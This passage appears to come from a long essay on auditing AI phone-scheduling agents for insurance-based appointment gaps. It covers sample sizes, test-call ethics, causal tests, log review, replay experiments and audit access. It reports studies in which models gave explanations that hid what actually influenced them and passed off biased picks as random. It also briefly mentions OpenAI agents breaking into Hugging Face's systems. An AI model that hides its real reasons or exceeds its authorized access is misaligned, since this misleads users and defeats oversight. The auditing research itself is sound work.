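*pairs needed = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − g²))² / g²*

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size *g*. In the example, the formula gives (1.96 × 0.648 + 0.84 × 0.574)² / 0.09, or about 34.1, which rounds up to 35 pairs.

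| Commercial callers booked | Medicaid callers booked | Expected disagreement | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.42 | 35 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.26 | 202 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.22 | 688 |

The exact version of McNemar's test, which uses the coin-toss probabilities directly, needs slightly more pairs, about 40 in the first row. Detecting a 5-point gap takes more than three times as many calls as detecting a 10-point gap. An audit of one clinic can therefore detect a large gap in a few weeks but will probably miss a small one. Pooling clinics that use the same product would give more pairs, although a gap in the pooled results might come from only a few of them.

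These numbers are only as accurate as the estimate of *D*. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimated a floor of 13.6% from their first four cases and 8.7% from all sixteen, so the number of cases they would need to expect 25 disagreements rose from 184 to 289. An auditor who plans from a few practice calls should allow a generous margin.

The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If ten pairs of calls are made on the same afternoon, the commercial caller may do better in all ten because the same Medicaid cap has been reached. This would look like strong evidence under McNemar's test, even though all ten results have the same cause. Spreading the calls over more weeks helps, but it gives the vendor more time to update the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that companies can change a hosted model without changing its name, so the auditor should check whether the results shifted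 partway through.

### The ethics of test calls

NHeLP's *Secret Shopper Surveys* explains that secret shoppers don't identify themselves as evaluators. They conceal this because a clinic that knew about the calls could temporarily change its settings, and a vendor could recognize the test numbers. NHeLP argues that these surveys show what enrollees experience when they try to book.

Test calls deceive staff who haven't agreed to take part, and they take up staff time. This objection is weaker when an AI agent answers, because staff are involved only if the agent transfers the call or puts the caller on a callback list. Testers can keep those conversations short, or hang up at the transfer if the audit concerns only the agent.

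The possible harm to patients is more serious. If testers accepted every offer in 40 pairs, with 90% of commercial callers and 60% of Medicaid callers booked, they would take 60 appointments. That is six weeks of new-patient visits at the ten-slot clinic, and some patients would wait longer while testers held those slots. Declining offers avoids most of this harm. For the few bookings they complete, testers should confirm the cancellation before hanging up, and the auditor should stop the study if cancellations fail.

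Test calls can also leave invented patients in a clinic's records, along with recordings and transcripts. The auditor should keep a list of the names used and ask the clinic to delete the entries afterward. Testers shouldn't use a real person's member number without that person's consent. Some states require everyone on a call to agree to being recorded, so testers may have to take written notes instead.

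Publishing a wrong result can harm a clinic. Before naming a clinic, the auditor should show it the results and ask about contracts, closures and staff absences when the calls were made. University researchers normally also need approval from an ethics board before starting.

### Federal secret-shopper surveys

Federal rules will require states to commission secret-shopper surveys of Medicaid managed care, the private plans that states pay to cover Medicaid enrollees. The requirement had not taken effect as of November 2026. It applies from a state's first contract period starting on or after July 9, 2028, according to the regulation, eCFR's *Network adequacy standards*. In *CMS Medicaid Managed Care Final Rule*, the consulting firm Mercer puts the start between January 1 and July 1, 2029, depending on the state. A state whose contracts start each July 1 would begin in 2029, because its 2028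 contract period would start eight days before the cutoff.

The requirement still seems to be in place despite this year's deregulation. CMS's *Medicaid and CHIP Policy Implementation Roadmap*, current as of April 2026, includes the surveys. On November 5, CMS proposed dropping various other requirements for healthcare providers, but the summary in The Legal 500's *Cutting Red Tape And Tightening Eligibility* (2026) mentions no change to the surveys. Many states already run their own surveys, according to Machledt and Yiu.

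Once the rule applies, an organization independent of the state's Medicaid agency and the plans must survey every plan each year, using a random sample of providers. A routine appointment must be available within 10 business days for outpatient mental health and addiction care, and within 15 for primary care and for obstetrics and gynecology. Each state must also set a limit for at least one other service. A plan complies if at least 90% of its survey results meet the limits, and the state must publish the results.

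Similar surveys have already begun for plans sold on the ACA exchanges. CMS's *Appointment Wait Time Secret Shopper Survey Technical Guidance for QHP Issuers* requires insurers to hire an outside firm whose callers pose as new patients. Priority Health's notice to medical offices, *CMS secret shopper survey assessing appointment wait times launches soon*, announced one such survey with the research firm Press Ganey.

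Neither requirement would reveal an insurance gap, because each compares waiting times with a fixed limit, not with the waiting times of patients who have other coverage. A primary care clinic could offer commercial callers a visit in 2 business days and Medicaid callers a visit in 14 business days and still meet the Medicaid limit. The Medicaid surveys would cover orthopedic clinics only in states that chose orthopedics as their additional service. A state could extend its survey by having the contractor call each sampled clinic again within minutes and name a commercial plan that the clinic accepts. This would roughly double the number of calls.

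## What test calls can show about the cause

Matched calls can establish that an insurance gap exists, but they may not reveal its cause, because systems that work differently can give identical answers. For example, one clinic might use a rules engine that removes the early slots whenever the caller has Medicaid, leaving the language model to offer the rest. Another clinic might have no such rule, but use a model that has access to the whole calendar and has learned to skip the same early slots for Medicaid callers. A tester could get the same offers from both clinics even after a thousand calls to each.

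Configured rules and vendor defaults are even harder to tell apart by phone, since they may differ only in who chose the instruction. A setting that withholds Monday's slots from Medicaid callers has the same effect whether a clinic manager asked for it or the vendor made it the default. Calls can still show that some explanations are much less likely than others.

### Twenty refusals in a row

Suppose an auditor places twenty pairs of matched calls to one clinic. The agent books all twenty commercial callers and refuses all twenty Medicaid callers. One explanation is a configured rule against Medicaid that the system carries out 98% of the time, with an occasional exception when the software hears "Medicare" instead. Another is a learned tendency to refuse Medicaid callers 70% of the time. If the calls are independent, the probability of twenty refusals is:

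*with the rule: 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67*

*with the learned tendency: 0.70²⁰ ≈ 0.0008*

Twenty refusals are therefore about 840 times as probable with the rule as with the tendency. To update her opinion, the auditor multiplies her earlier odds of the rule against the tendency by this likelihood ratio. If she had thought the learned tendency ten times as likely as the rule, she should now think the rule 84 times as likely as the tendency.

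A few exceptions would greatly change the result. If the agent had booked one of the twenty Medicaid callers, the ratio would drop to about 40, and with two bookings it would drop to 2. With three, the evidence would favor the learned tendency by about 11 to 1. The auditor should check whether the agent had the right plan in each exceptional call, because one mistaken plan name could remove most of the evidence.

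The ratio of 840 also applies only to those two explanations. A vendor default that the system carries out 98% of the time would produce twenty refusals with a probability of 0.67, the same as the configured rule. So would a learned tendency to refuse 98% of the time. Another two hundred calls wouldn't separate the three, because any given result is equally likely under all of them.

The auditor also had no particular reason to assume a tendency of 70%. If she treats every tendency from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the probability of twenty refusals from a learned tendency is 1/21, or about 0.048. The evidence then favors the rule by only 14 to 1, and she still can't tell whether the rule was configured or a vendor default.

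### Eight further tests

To learn more about the cause, the auditor has to look beyond the difference between two plans, for example at the wording of the call or another clinic's results. The table lists the result each cause would usually produce.

| Test | Configured rule | Vendor default | Learned behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same call | Same result if the calendar is unchanged | Same result if the calendar is unchanged | Result may vary |
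| Reword the insurance statement | No change | No change | Result may change |
| Try many plans, ordered by payment rate | Sharp break between restricted plans and the rest | Gradual change, if a formula uses expected income | Results follow what the model associates with each plan |
| State the insurance early or late | Agent withdraws a forbidden slot once it knows the plan | Depends on when the software applies the default | Late statement can't affect the first offer |
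| Try the human line and web booking | Same gap, if all three share the rule | Gap only with the agent, if the default belongs to it | Gap only with the agent |
| Call the vendor's other customers | Gap differs between clinics | Similar gap wherever the default remains | Similar gap with the same model and similar prompts |
| Compare dates of changes | Gap changes with clinic policy | Gap changes with the vendor's settings | Gap changes with the model |
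| Run the bare model in a laboratory | No gap | No gap | Gap |

None of these predictions is certain, and each test has at least one case that defeats it.

### Varying the calls

A fixed rule can look random if the calendar changes between calls. Under the ten-slot cap, for example, a Medicaid caller may get a date in the morning and a refusal in the afternoon. A high instability floor is therefore evidence of a model's influence only if the calendar was the same for each call.

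A learned response can also look as regular as a rule. Gillani and Baig (2026, *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*) had seven language models choose among invented doctors and repeated some of the choices five times. On average, the most common answer made up 73% of the repeats for the least consistent model and 99% for the most consistent. An agent built on a model that consistent could seem to be following a rule, with rare exceptions.

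For the rewording test, callers might say "I'm on Medicaid", "my coverage is through the state" or the name of the plan. Rules normally use the stored plan code, so the phrasing shouldn't matter once the software has identified the plan. The test is unreliable when the phrasing changes the code. If an insurer sells both commercial and Medicaid plans, the software may take the company's name to mean a commercial plan, and the rule then lets that caller through. The gap would seem to come from how the model responds to wording, even though a rule caused it.

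Getting the same result after rewording a request doesn't establish that a configured rule is the cause either. When Gillani and Baig reversed the order of the lines describing each doctor, or changed their format, patient ratings and fees still affected the models' choices in much the same way. A learned response to "Medicaid" could likewise persist through every rewording a tester tries.

Testing several plans gives more detail than comparing two. Suppose the clinic accepts five plans that pay $180, $150, $120, $90 and $75 for a visit, and the last two are Medicaid plans. Waits of 6, 6, 6, 21 and 21 days would suggest a rule about Medicaid. Waits of 6, 9, 13, 18 and 21 days would suggest a score based on payment. If payment made no difference and no two waits were equal, there would be a 1 in 120 chance that the waits rose with every drop in payment.

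But a clinic can configure a rule that ranks every plan by payment, and a vendor can ship a formula with a cutoff, so the two patterns don't reliably separate those causes. A language model with a vague revenue target might also roughly reproduce the payment order from general knowledge about insurers. To tell whether the system is using actual payments or insurers' reputations, the auditor needs plans for which the two differ, such as a Medicaid plan that pays this clinic more than one of its commercial plans does. She may not find such a pair, since outsiders often don't know what a practice receives from each plan.

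A caller can also withhold the name of her plan until the agent has offered a date. If the agent then withdraws the slot, software has probably checked the plan against a rule, although the model may have reacted to the plan by itself. If the agent keeps the offer but never offers that slot to callers who name the plan at the start, learned behavior becomes more plausible. This inference fails if the clinic's rule runs only during the slot search, because the rule would miss a plan named afterward. The test is also impossible with agents that insist on checking coverage first, or with returning patients whose plans are already in the record.

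### Comparing channels, clinics and dates

The clinic's website and human schedulers may use the same calendar as the AI agent. If the website offers both callers the visit in 6 days but the agent offers the Medicaid caller only the one in 21 days, the shared calendar probably doesn't contain the rule. The clinic may still have put a rule in the agent alone, for instance in its system prompt. The website may also use different visit types or serve only existing patients, so the auditor has to check that all three channels offer the same kind of appointment.

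Finding the gap on the human line doesn't identify the cause either. The receptionists and the agent may follow the same written policy, or the vendor may have copied the receptionists' habits when it set up the agent. Or the receptionists may restrict Medicaid patients for one reason and the agent may disfavor them for another.

Calls to the vendor's other customers can provide strong evidence of the cause, depending on how many clinics set their own insurance rules. Suppose four other clinics using the same product all show the gap. If 20% of clinics restrict Medicaid patients on their own, four unrelated clinics would all do so 0.16% of the time. If the cause is a vendor default that 80% of customers leave in place, all four would show the gap 41% of the time. The result is therefore 256 times as likely under the vendor default.

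In some specialties, restrictions are much more common. The audit of Cook County clinics, which predates these agents, found that clinics refused about two-thirds of callers with public coverage. If two-thirds of clinics had their own restrictions, all four would show the gap 20% of the time, and the ratio would be only about 2 to 1. The gaps would also fit a learned response if all the customers use the same model. To test whether the model or the vendor's settings caused the gaps, the auditor could call customers of another vendor that uses the same model.

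If an auditor places matched calls every week for several months, the date a gap first appears can help identify its cause. A gap that appears in the week after a clinic changes its Medicaid policy suggests a configured rule, while one just after a model update suggests learned behavior. But a vendor may release new prompts and settings with a new model, and a clinic may change its contracts in the same week. If the gap appears at several unrelated customers on the same date, one clinic's policy is an unlikely cause, but either the new model or the vendor's new prompts and settings could still be responsible.

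In a laboratory test, the auditor gives the bare model a neutral prompt, an invented calendar and the test callers' words. This requires knowing which model the vendor uses, and the vendor may have trained it further. A gap in the laboratory means that the model could cause one at the clinic, but not that it did, since the clinic's software may not let the model choose slots.

Finding no gap in the laboratory is also weak evidence, because the system prompt can change the model's behavior. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that the system prompt in Anthropic's Claude app often greatly reduced the biases they studied in Claude models. A vendor's prompt might likewise reduce a bias, or create one that the model lacks without it.

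Combining several tests can narrow the possible causes if the tests fail in different cases. Suppose the gap appears only with the agent, four of the vendor's other customers show no gap, and it began in the week the clinic changed its Medicaid contracts. These results suggest that the cause is a rule the clinic put into its agent. But the vendor could also have caused the gap by entering the new contracts incorrectly, so the auditor couldn't conclude that the clinic had chosen to delay anyone.

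### Asking the agent why

Asking the agent why it offered a later date may not reveal the cause. A rules engine can remove the early slots before the language model receives the list, so the model may have no information about why they are missing. If the model's own training caused the delay, its explanation may omit that cause, as two studies from 2026 suggest.

Gillani and Baig's audit compared what influenced models' choices with the reasons they gave. It tested six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each model chose among five invented family doctors and explained its choice in one or two sentences. The researchers varied the doctors' ratings, reviews, fees, experience and other details independently, and used names to signal gender and ethnicity. Because these details varied at random, the researchers could trace differences in how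 often the models chose a doctor to individual details.

Across 40,068 responses, ratings and fees had the largest effects. A doctor's average chance of selection was 20%, and raising the rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased it by 31.4 percentage points. A female name added 2.5 points. Compared with names that signaled a white doctor, Hispanic and South Asian names added nearly 3 points and Black names 1.3, while East Asian names made no clear difference. Studies of human decisions have usually found discrimination in the opposite direction.

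Gender and ethnicity each appeared in at most 0.03% of the models' stated reasons. Half the doctors had female names, so an advantage of 2.5 points implies that gender moved about 3 choices in 100 from a man to a woman. Even if the short explanations left out small influences and included gender only when it decided the choice, it would have appeared about a hundred times as often.

The effect sizes are less certain. Results differed between names meant to signal the same gender and ethnicity, so the names must have carried other associations. Small models' explanations may also differ from those of the larger models that patients use. The study tested doctors' names rather than patients' insurance, but it shows that a model's stated reasons can omit an influence that appears over repeated choices.

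Betley and colleagues found the same problem in larger and newer models. They asked for the most accurate estimates of quantities that are hard to check, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, but added a note about a bet. In some runs, an estimate above a threshold would send a donation to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause. In others, the causes were swapped. The threshold was each model's median estimate without the note, so a model unaffected by the note should have sent the donation to the good cause about half the time.

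Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. The reasoning from Qwen and Gemini models often included an explicit aim to favor the good cause. Claude models often described their estimate as honest while revising it until it crossed the threshold. For every model, most final answers didn't mention the influence, and users normally read only the final answer. A caller would likewise hear only the agent's reply, not its reasoning.

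Another of their experiments resembles choosing between two equally suitable appointment slots. Models had to pick one of two leisure activities at random, without using their own preferences. GPT-5.5's choices still correlated strongly with the preferences it had stated elsewhere (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could consult a clock for a random number. It didn't fall further because the model often decided how to interpret the number after seeing it. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Models usually presented their picks as random.

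Betley and colleagues developed most of these tasks on Claude models and chose them partly because they produced a bias in those models, so the results are not a fair ranking of models. None of the tasks involved insurance. The researchers also don't know why models deny being biased. A model may be trying to be fair but unable to detect what influences it, or its training may have discouraged it from admitting bias. In either case, an agent's assurance that insurance made no difference is weak evidence.

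The study also explains why a recording of one call can't settle the matter. Bias appears only as a difference between many answers, so Betley and colleagues couldn't say whether any particular answer was biased. They estimated the share of biased answers instead. Applied to refusals, their formula is:

*share of Medicaid calls affected = (Medicaid refusal rate − commercial refusal rate) / (1 − commercial refusal rate)*

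If an agent refuses 65% of Medicaid callers and 30% of commercial callers, the estimated share of Medicaid calls in which the bias operates is (0.65 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or one half. This assumes that the bias always leads to a refusal when it operates and that the agent otherwise treats Medicaid callers like commercial ones. In 100 Medicaid calls, the bias would produce 50 refusals, and ordinary reasons would produce 15 among the other 50 callers. Any one refusal could have either cause, and the agent's explanation might sound the same.

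An agent's explanation can still be a useful lead if it is specific enough to test. If an agent tells several callers that one surgeon sees Medicaid patients only on Thursdays, the model may have read this in its system prompt or invented it. Either way, the auditor can check whether Medicaid callers ever get an appointment with that surgeon on another day.

### Earlier audits of online advertising

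Researchers studying online advertising have faced the same problem. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) describes tests in which simulated users set their gender to male or female on Google's settings page. The female accounts saw fewer ads related to high-paying jobs. The researchers found evidence of discrimination but couldn't identify its cause, and they called for further investigation by "those with visibility into the ad ecosystem".

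*Discrimination in Online Advertising* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2018) examined how several parties might contribute to a job ad being shown mainly to men, and who might be legally liable. An advertiser can choose to show the ad only to men, for example, or the platform's software can steer an ad meant for everyone toward men. Federal law gives online platforms some immunity for content that others provide, but the paper argued that Google might lose this protection if its algorithms alone caused the skew. Auditors therefore had a practical reason to distinguish the platform's contribution from the advertiser's.

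Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested Facebook's ad delivery by spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. They ran the ads they were comparing at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so any difference in who saw them had to come from how Facebook handled their content. Ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was over 90% men, while ads for janitor jobs reached one that was over 65% women.

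The researchers then tested which part of the ad affected who saw it. With only a web link and a blank image, the audience was 48% men for a bodybuilding ad and 40% men for a cosmetics ad. Adding text or a headline changed little, but adding the pictures produced a large gap. On average, the complete bodybuilding ad reached over 75% men and the complete cosmetics ad over 90% women. When they swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour. Users' click rates had not changed significantly, so their reactions probably didn't cause the reversal.

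In one test, Ali and colleagues made the pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square while software could still read the image. Among all American users, the invisible pictures chosen to appeal to men reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with 45% for those chosen to appeal to women. Viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying the images automatically.

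*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested whether Facebook was matching job ads to people by their qualifications. The researchers paired ads for jobs with similar requirements but different workforces, so differences in qualifications couldn't explain why one ad would reach more men than the other. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. Facebook's delivery followed the existing gender pattern for all three pairs of jobs tested. LinkedIn's showed no significant skew in eight of nine runs.

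Imana and colleagues also tested two advertiser objectives on Facebook, first "conversions" (viewers likely to act on the ad) and then "reach" (as many viewers as possible). The gender gap was smaller with reach but remained significant in at least two of three runs for each job category. An advertiser who asks for conversions may bear some responsibility for a skew, but the researchers held the platform responsible for the skew that remained with reach.

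### What carries over to scheduling

An auditor can pair insurance plans much as the jobs were paired. Matched calls already use plans that cover the same doctors, and the auditor can also choose plans with the same authorization requirements. Any remaining gap then can't come from contracts or paperwork, just as a gap between the two driver ads couldn't come from qualifications. The change in objective is also relevant, because a clinic's instruction to favor "high-value" appointments resembles a request for conversions. But only the clinic or its vendor can change that instruction, so a caller can't repeat that experiment.

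The transparent pictures worked because the software could read them but viewers couldn't see them. An auditor could do something similar with volunteers insured by a company that sells both commercial and Medicaid plans. They would give only the company's name and their member number, leaving the eligibility check to identify the plan. If the gap appears only when callers say "Medicaid" aloud, the spoken word is affecting the outcome, through either the model or a keyword rule. If the gap appears without the word, something is using the result of the eligibility check. That could be a rules engine or the model, which may also read the result.

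Ad auditors also had advantages that test callers lack. They set the budget and audience, received the platform's delivery reports, and counted at least several hundred showings of each ad. A caller controls only what she says, and an audit may include only a few dozen calls to a clinic. Paired ads can also run simultaneously, while the clinic's calendar changes between calls.

A scheduling auditor could gain some of this control by becoming the vendor's customer. She would set up a test clinic with an invented calendar, add no insurance rules, keep the vendor's default settings and have testers phone it. A gap there couldn't come from a rule she had configured. But the vendor might refuse the account or forbid such tests in its contract. Its template for a small test clinic might also differ from its template for a large orthopedic practice.

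Even a successful test of this kind would leave both the vendor's defaults and the model as possible causes. The advertising audits had a similar limit. Researchers traced the skew to Facebook's delivery system, but Ali and colleagues didn't know exactly how its image classifier worked, and Imana and colleagues couldn't see which data it had learned from. Someone with inside access to a scheduling system would have to replay the same call with one part switched off to separate the effects of its parts.

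## Records and experiments inside the system

When a caller with Medicaid and knee pain hears that the clinic has no openings next week, an auditor with inside access can check the call log, which contains the language model's search request and the list of slots the search returned. If the request differed from a commercially insured caller's only in the plan, and the list was empty, the cause came before the model's reply. If the list held six slots and the model mentioned none of them, the cause was either the model's own tendency or its instructions.

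The auditor has to read the model's search request as well as the result. If the model searches only Thursday afternoon for Medicaid callers, it will get an empty list, and someone who saw only the list would wrongly blame the rules engine.

### What each record proves

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rule table and its change history | Whether an insurance rule existed on the day of the call, and which account entered it | Whether the software applied it to this call, and why someone wrote it |
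| System prompt, with the author of each part | Whether the model had an instruction about insurance or revenue, and from whom | How the model interpreted it |
| Vendor template versions | Whether a setting came with the product or the clinic added it | Whether anyone at the clinic knew about it |
| Tool-call logs | The step at which two callers' results first differed | Why that step treated them differently |
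| Waitlist scores and their inputs | Whether the payer or the expected payment changed a patient's rank | Who chose the formula |
| Model versions, with dates | Whether the gap began with a new model | Whether a new prompt arrived the same day |
| Contract and written instructions to the vendor | Which party asked for a setting | Whether the vendor carried out the request |

Comparing the vendor's template with the clinic's live settings can help show where a line about Medicaid came from, which phone calls cannot. If the line appears in both, it is probably a vendor default. If it appears only in the clinic's settings, someone added it for that clinic. The account that entered it may belong to the vendor's installer, who was following the clinic's instructions, so the auditor also needs the written request.

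Scheduling rules can cause insurance differences even if none of them mentions insurance, because a rule about location or visit type can have the same effect. Learned behavior doesn't appear in the rule table, so an auditor can only infer it from what the model did with the slots it received, then test that inference by experiment.

The records are also spread across several companies. The clinic usually has the rules, the vendor has the templates and logs, and the model's developer knows when it changed the model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes AI products as the output of such chains of suppliers, which often disclose little about their dependencies. Some of the versions may no longer exist when someone asks for them, as in the fictional hiring dispute described earlier.

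### Whether anyone reads the logs

Splitting a decision into stages produces more records, but a bias can still pass through every stage unnoticed. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?*, Arslan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini assign scarce hospital beds in a simulated disaster. The patients came in pairs that were medically identical but differed in one attribute, such as nationality or religion. In one version, a single model assessed the patients, assigned the beds and audited its own decisions. In the other, nine agents split these tasks.

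The single model and the nine agents gave the paired patients different outcomes at similar rates, in 6.9% and 6.1% of pairs. The single model flagged well under 1% of its own decisions as breaking any of five policies, while the separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy. The auditors missed 18.4% of the biased outcomes when they had time to review every case, and 43.8% when they could review only one per round. The second figure is consistent with 32 biased pairs, of which the auditors reviewed 21 and caught 18, so most of the misses were cases they never reviewed.

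When the auditors started with denials and with decisions whose stated reasons named a protected attribute, they reached 91.7% of the biased cases instead of 65.6%. The study used one model, had few biased pairs, and did not vary insurance. But a health system could similarly start its log review with Medicaid calls that ended without an appointment, then compare them with similar calls involving commercial insurance.

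### Replaying calls

Logs show where two calls diverged. To find out what would have happened under different settings, the auditor can replay the calls in a test copy of the system with one part changed. The copy needs the calendar as it stood at the time and the saved replies from the eligibility service, and its bookings must not reach the real clinic.

She can then delete the insurance rule, replace the vendor's prompt with a plain one, or substitute another model. She can also keep the model but hide the caller's plan from it, while still sending the plan to the rules engine. Hiding the plan is often more informative than substituting a model, because another model may differ in many ways unrelated to insurance. She should run all eight combinations of the three on-off switches.

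Replay avoids some of the worst problems of a phone audit, because both callers face the same calendar and thousands of runs take no slots from patients. But a saved caller can't answer a question the original agent never asked. A person or a program has to supply the answer from a fact sheet, which should be the same for both plans.

The auditor must also check that the copy behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and reran each state five times. The five runs always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the random number sequence that decided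 which tools failed, and restoring it removed every difference. The test involved no language model, and the differences never changed the final score, so their practical importance is uncertain. But an eligibility check that times out at random could cause the same kind of mismatch in a scheduling replay.

The remedy is to replay some calls unchanged and report how often the results match the originals. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reports such a match rate instead of assuming an exact replay, because hosted models don't always repeat their answers. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restart a failed run with a corrected action and, as a placebo, with the agent's original action. They credit the correction only with the difference in success. They also caution that an effective correction need not address the earliest cause of a failure. For instance, a more persistent model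 might book the Medicaid caller in a later week even though a rule had blocked the earlier one.

### When the rule and the model combine

Suppose an auditor replays calls from the knee-pain clinic with two switches. One turns the clinic's insurance rule on or off, and the other shows the model the caller's plan or hides it. The vendor's prompt stays the same throughout. She gets these booking rates:

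| Insurance rule | Plan visible to the model | Commercial callers booked | Medicaid callers booked | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | No | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| On | No | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| Off | Yes | 90% | 85% | 5 |
| On | Yes | 90% | 50% | 40 |

The rule alone produces a gap of 20 points and the model alone produces 5, but together they produce 40. The remaining 15 points belong to the combination:

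*40 − 20 − 5 = 15*

This could happen if the model stops after one empty search for Medicaid callers but tries later weeks for everyone else. Without the rule, the first search usually finds an opening, so stopping early rarely leaves a caller without an appointment. With the rule, many first searches come back empty, so stopping early does so much more often.

The clinic could argue that its rule accounts for only 20 of the 40 points, because the rule alone produces a 20-point gap. The vendor could reply that the rule accounts for 35, because deleting it would shrink the gap from 40 points to 5. Both calculations are correct, but neither method gives the rule and the model shares that add up to 40. By the vendor's method, the model's share is 20, because hiding the plan from it would remove 20 points, and the shares total 55. By the clinic's method, the model's share is the 5 points it produces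 alone, and the shares total 25.

Shah discusses the same problem for agents that fail only when two steps both go wrong. Depending on the method, each step can seem fully responsible or not responsible at all. He uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Here the rule adds 20 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, and the model adds 5 or 20:

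*rule: (20 + 35) / 2 = 27.5*

*model: (5 + 20) / 2 = 12.5*

These shares add up to 40, but they depend on dividing the joint effect equally. Nothing in the replays supports an equal split over any other, so no single division of blame is correct. The replays do establish that 5 points would remain without the rule, and 20 would remain if the plan were hidden from the model.

Measuring a joint effect takes many runs. If the runs are independent, the 15-point effect would have a margin of error of about 14 points with 200 calls per plan in each of the four setups. With 1,000 calls per plan in each setup, or 8,000 in total, the margin would be about 6 points. No clinic would tolerate that many test calls on its phone lines, but a test environment could run them.

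No one has published such an experiment for insurance, but researchers have found prompts and models combining in this way in hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the models showed almost no bias. Adding details about the company Meta to the prompt led GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, and returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10%. An auditor who replays calls with a shortened prompt could therefore miss a gap that the full prompt produces.

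### Why someone wrote the rule

Replay can show that a rule causes a gap, but not why someone set the rule. Suppose the change history shows that on March 3 the clinic's scheduling manager limited new Medicaid patients to Tuesday at 2:00 and Thursday at 9:00. She may have wanted to keep the other slots for patients whose insurance pays more, or the only employee who handles Medicaid authorizations may work at those times. The rule and the wait for callers would be the same in both cases.

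An email about improving the payer mix would support the first explanation, while a staff roster and complaints about unauthorized visits would support the second. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, lists meeting notes, decision logs and internal risk assessments among the records auditors should receive. It is easier to confirm a motive from such records than to rule one out, because people who want to delay Medicaid patients may avoid saying so in writing.

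Intent can also exist without any effect, as it may have at Mayo. If the agent learned the behavior, there may be no motive to find. Still, if the vendor had found in testing before launch that the agent booked fewer Medicaid callers, the test report would show that the vendor knew.

### How much access an audit needs

In early 2024, publicly known outside audits of leading AI systems relied mainly on black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more. They distinguished white-box access, which covers a model's internal workings, from "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, data and deployment details. They wrote that black-box auditors can't study a system's components separately and have trouble tracing a problem to the decision that caused it. They also warned that a weak audit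 can do harm by creating unwarranted trust in the system.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that audits need at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It did not settle when an audit needs deeper access. In November, Goyal, Cen and Ho studied this question in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which used small neural networks as auditors in its experiments.

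In one task, auditing networks estimated the gap between two groups in the predictions of simple classifiers. Seeing inside the classifiers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was large enough to use them. In the second task, the networks tried to detect when a developer had reported the classifier's answer to a different input. They did no better than guessing when they saw only the final predictions, and they improved as they saw more of the classifier's internals.

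For scheduling, these results suggest that matched calls are a sound way to measure an insurance gap but a poor way to catch a vendor that supplies false evidence. The results don't weaken Casper and colleagues' point about components, because neither task involved identifying which part of a system caused a gap. In the example above, test calls could find the 40-point gap but not how it divides into 20, 5 and 15 points.

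The study also measured access to a model's internals, which a scheduling audit may not need. The rule table, prompts and tool-call logs are ordinary business records, and an auditor could usually use them to tell a configured rule from a vendor default. Access to the internals helps mainly with learned behavior. For example, Karvonen and Marks neutralized the signals for race and gender inside four open-weight models, and the bias typically fell below 1 percentage point, which is strong evidence that those signals caused it. Running this test on a hosted model requires its developer's help.

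### Who can get inside

The health system can investigate most easily, since it can export its own rules and ask its vendor for the rest. It has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, when it can still require access to logs, old versions and a test environment. But it would have a conflict of interest if its own rule caused the gap.

A regulator is more independent, but its findings depend on what it requests. In Minnesota's review of Mayo, an export of the scheduling rules with their change history would have been much stronger evidence than the clinic's written answers.

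In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena a vendor that isn't a party to the case. This usually happens only after a judge allows the complaint to go forward, so patients may need evidence from test calls first. The vendor may also delete its logs before that ruling unless someone has asked it to preserve them.

A contracted auditor can examine only what the contract allows. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006:2025 specifies who may audit and certify organizations' systems for managing AI. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), it covers the auditors' impartiality but not which system they examine or what evidence they need. A certificate therefore doesn't show that an auditor read the scheduling system's prompt.

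Even a prominent investigation can be restricted in what it examines and publishes. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the inquiry covered only seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

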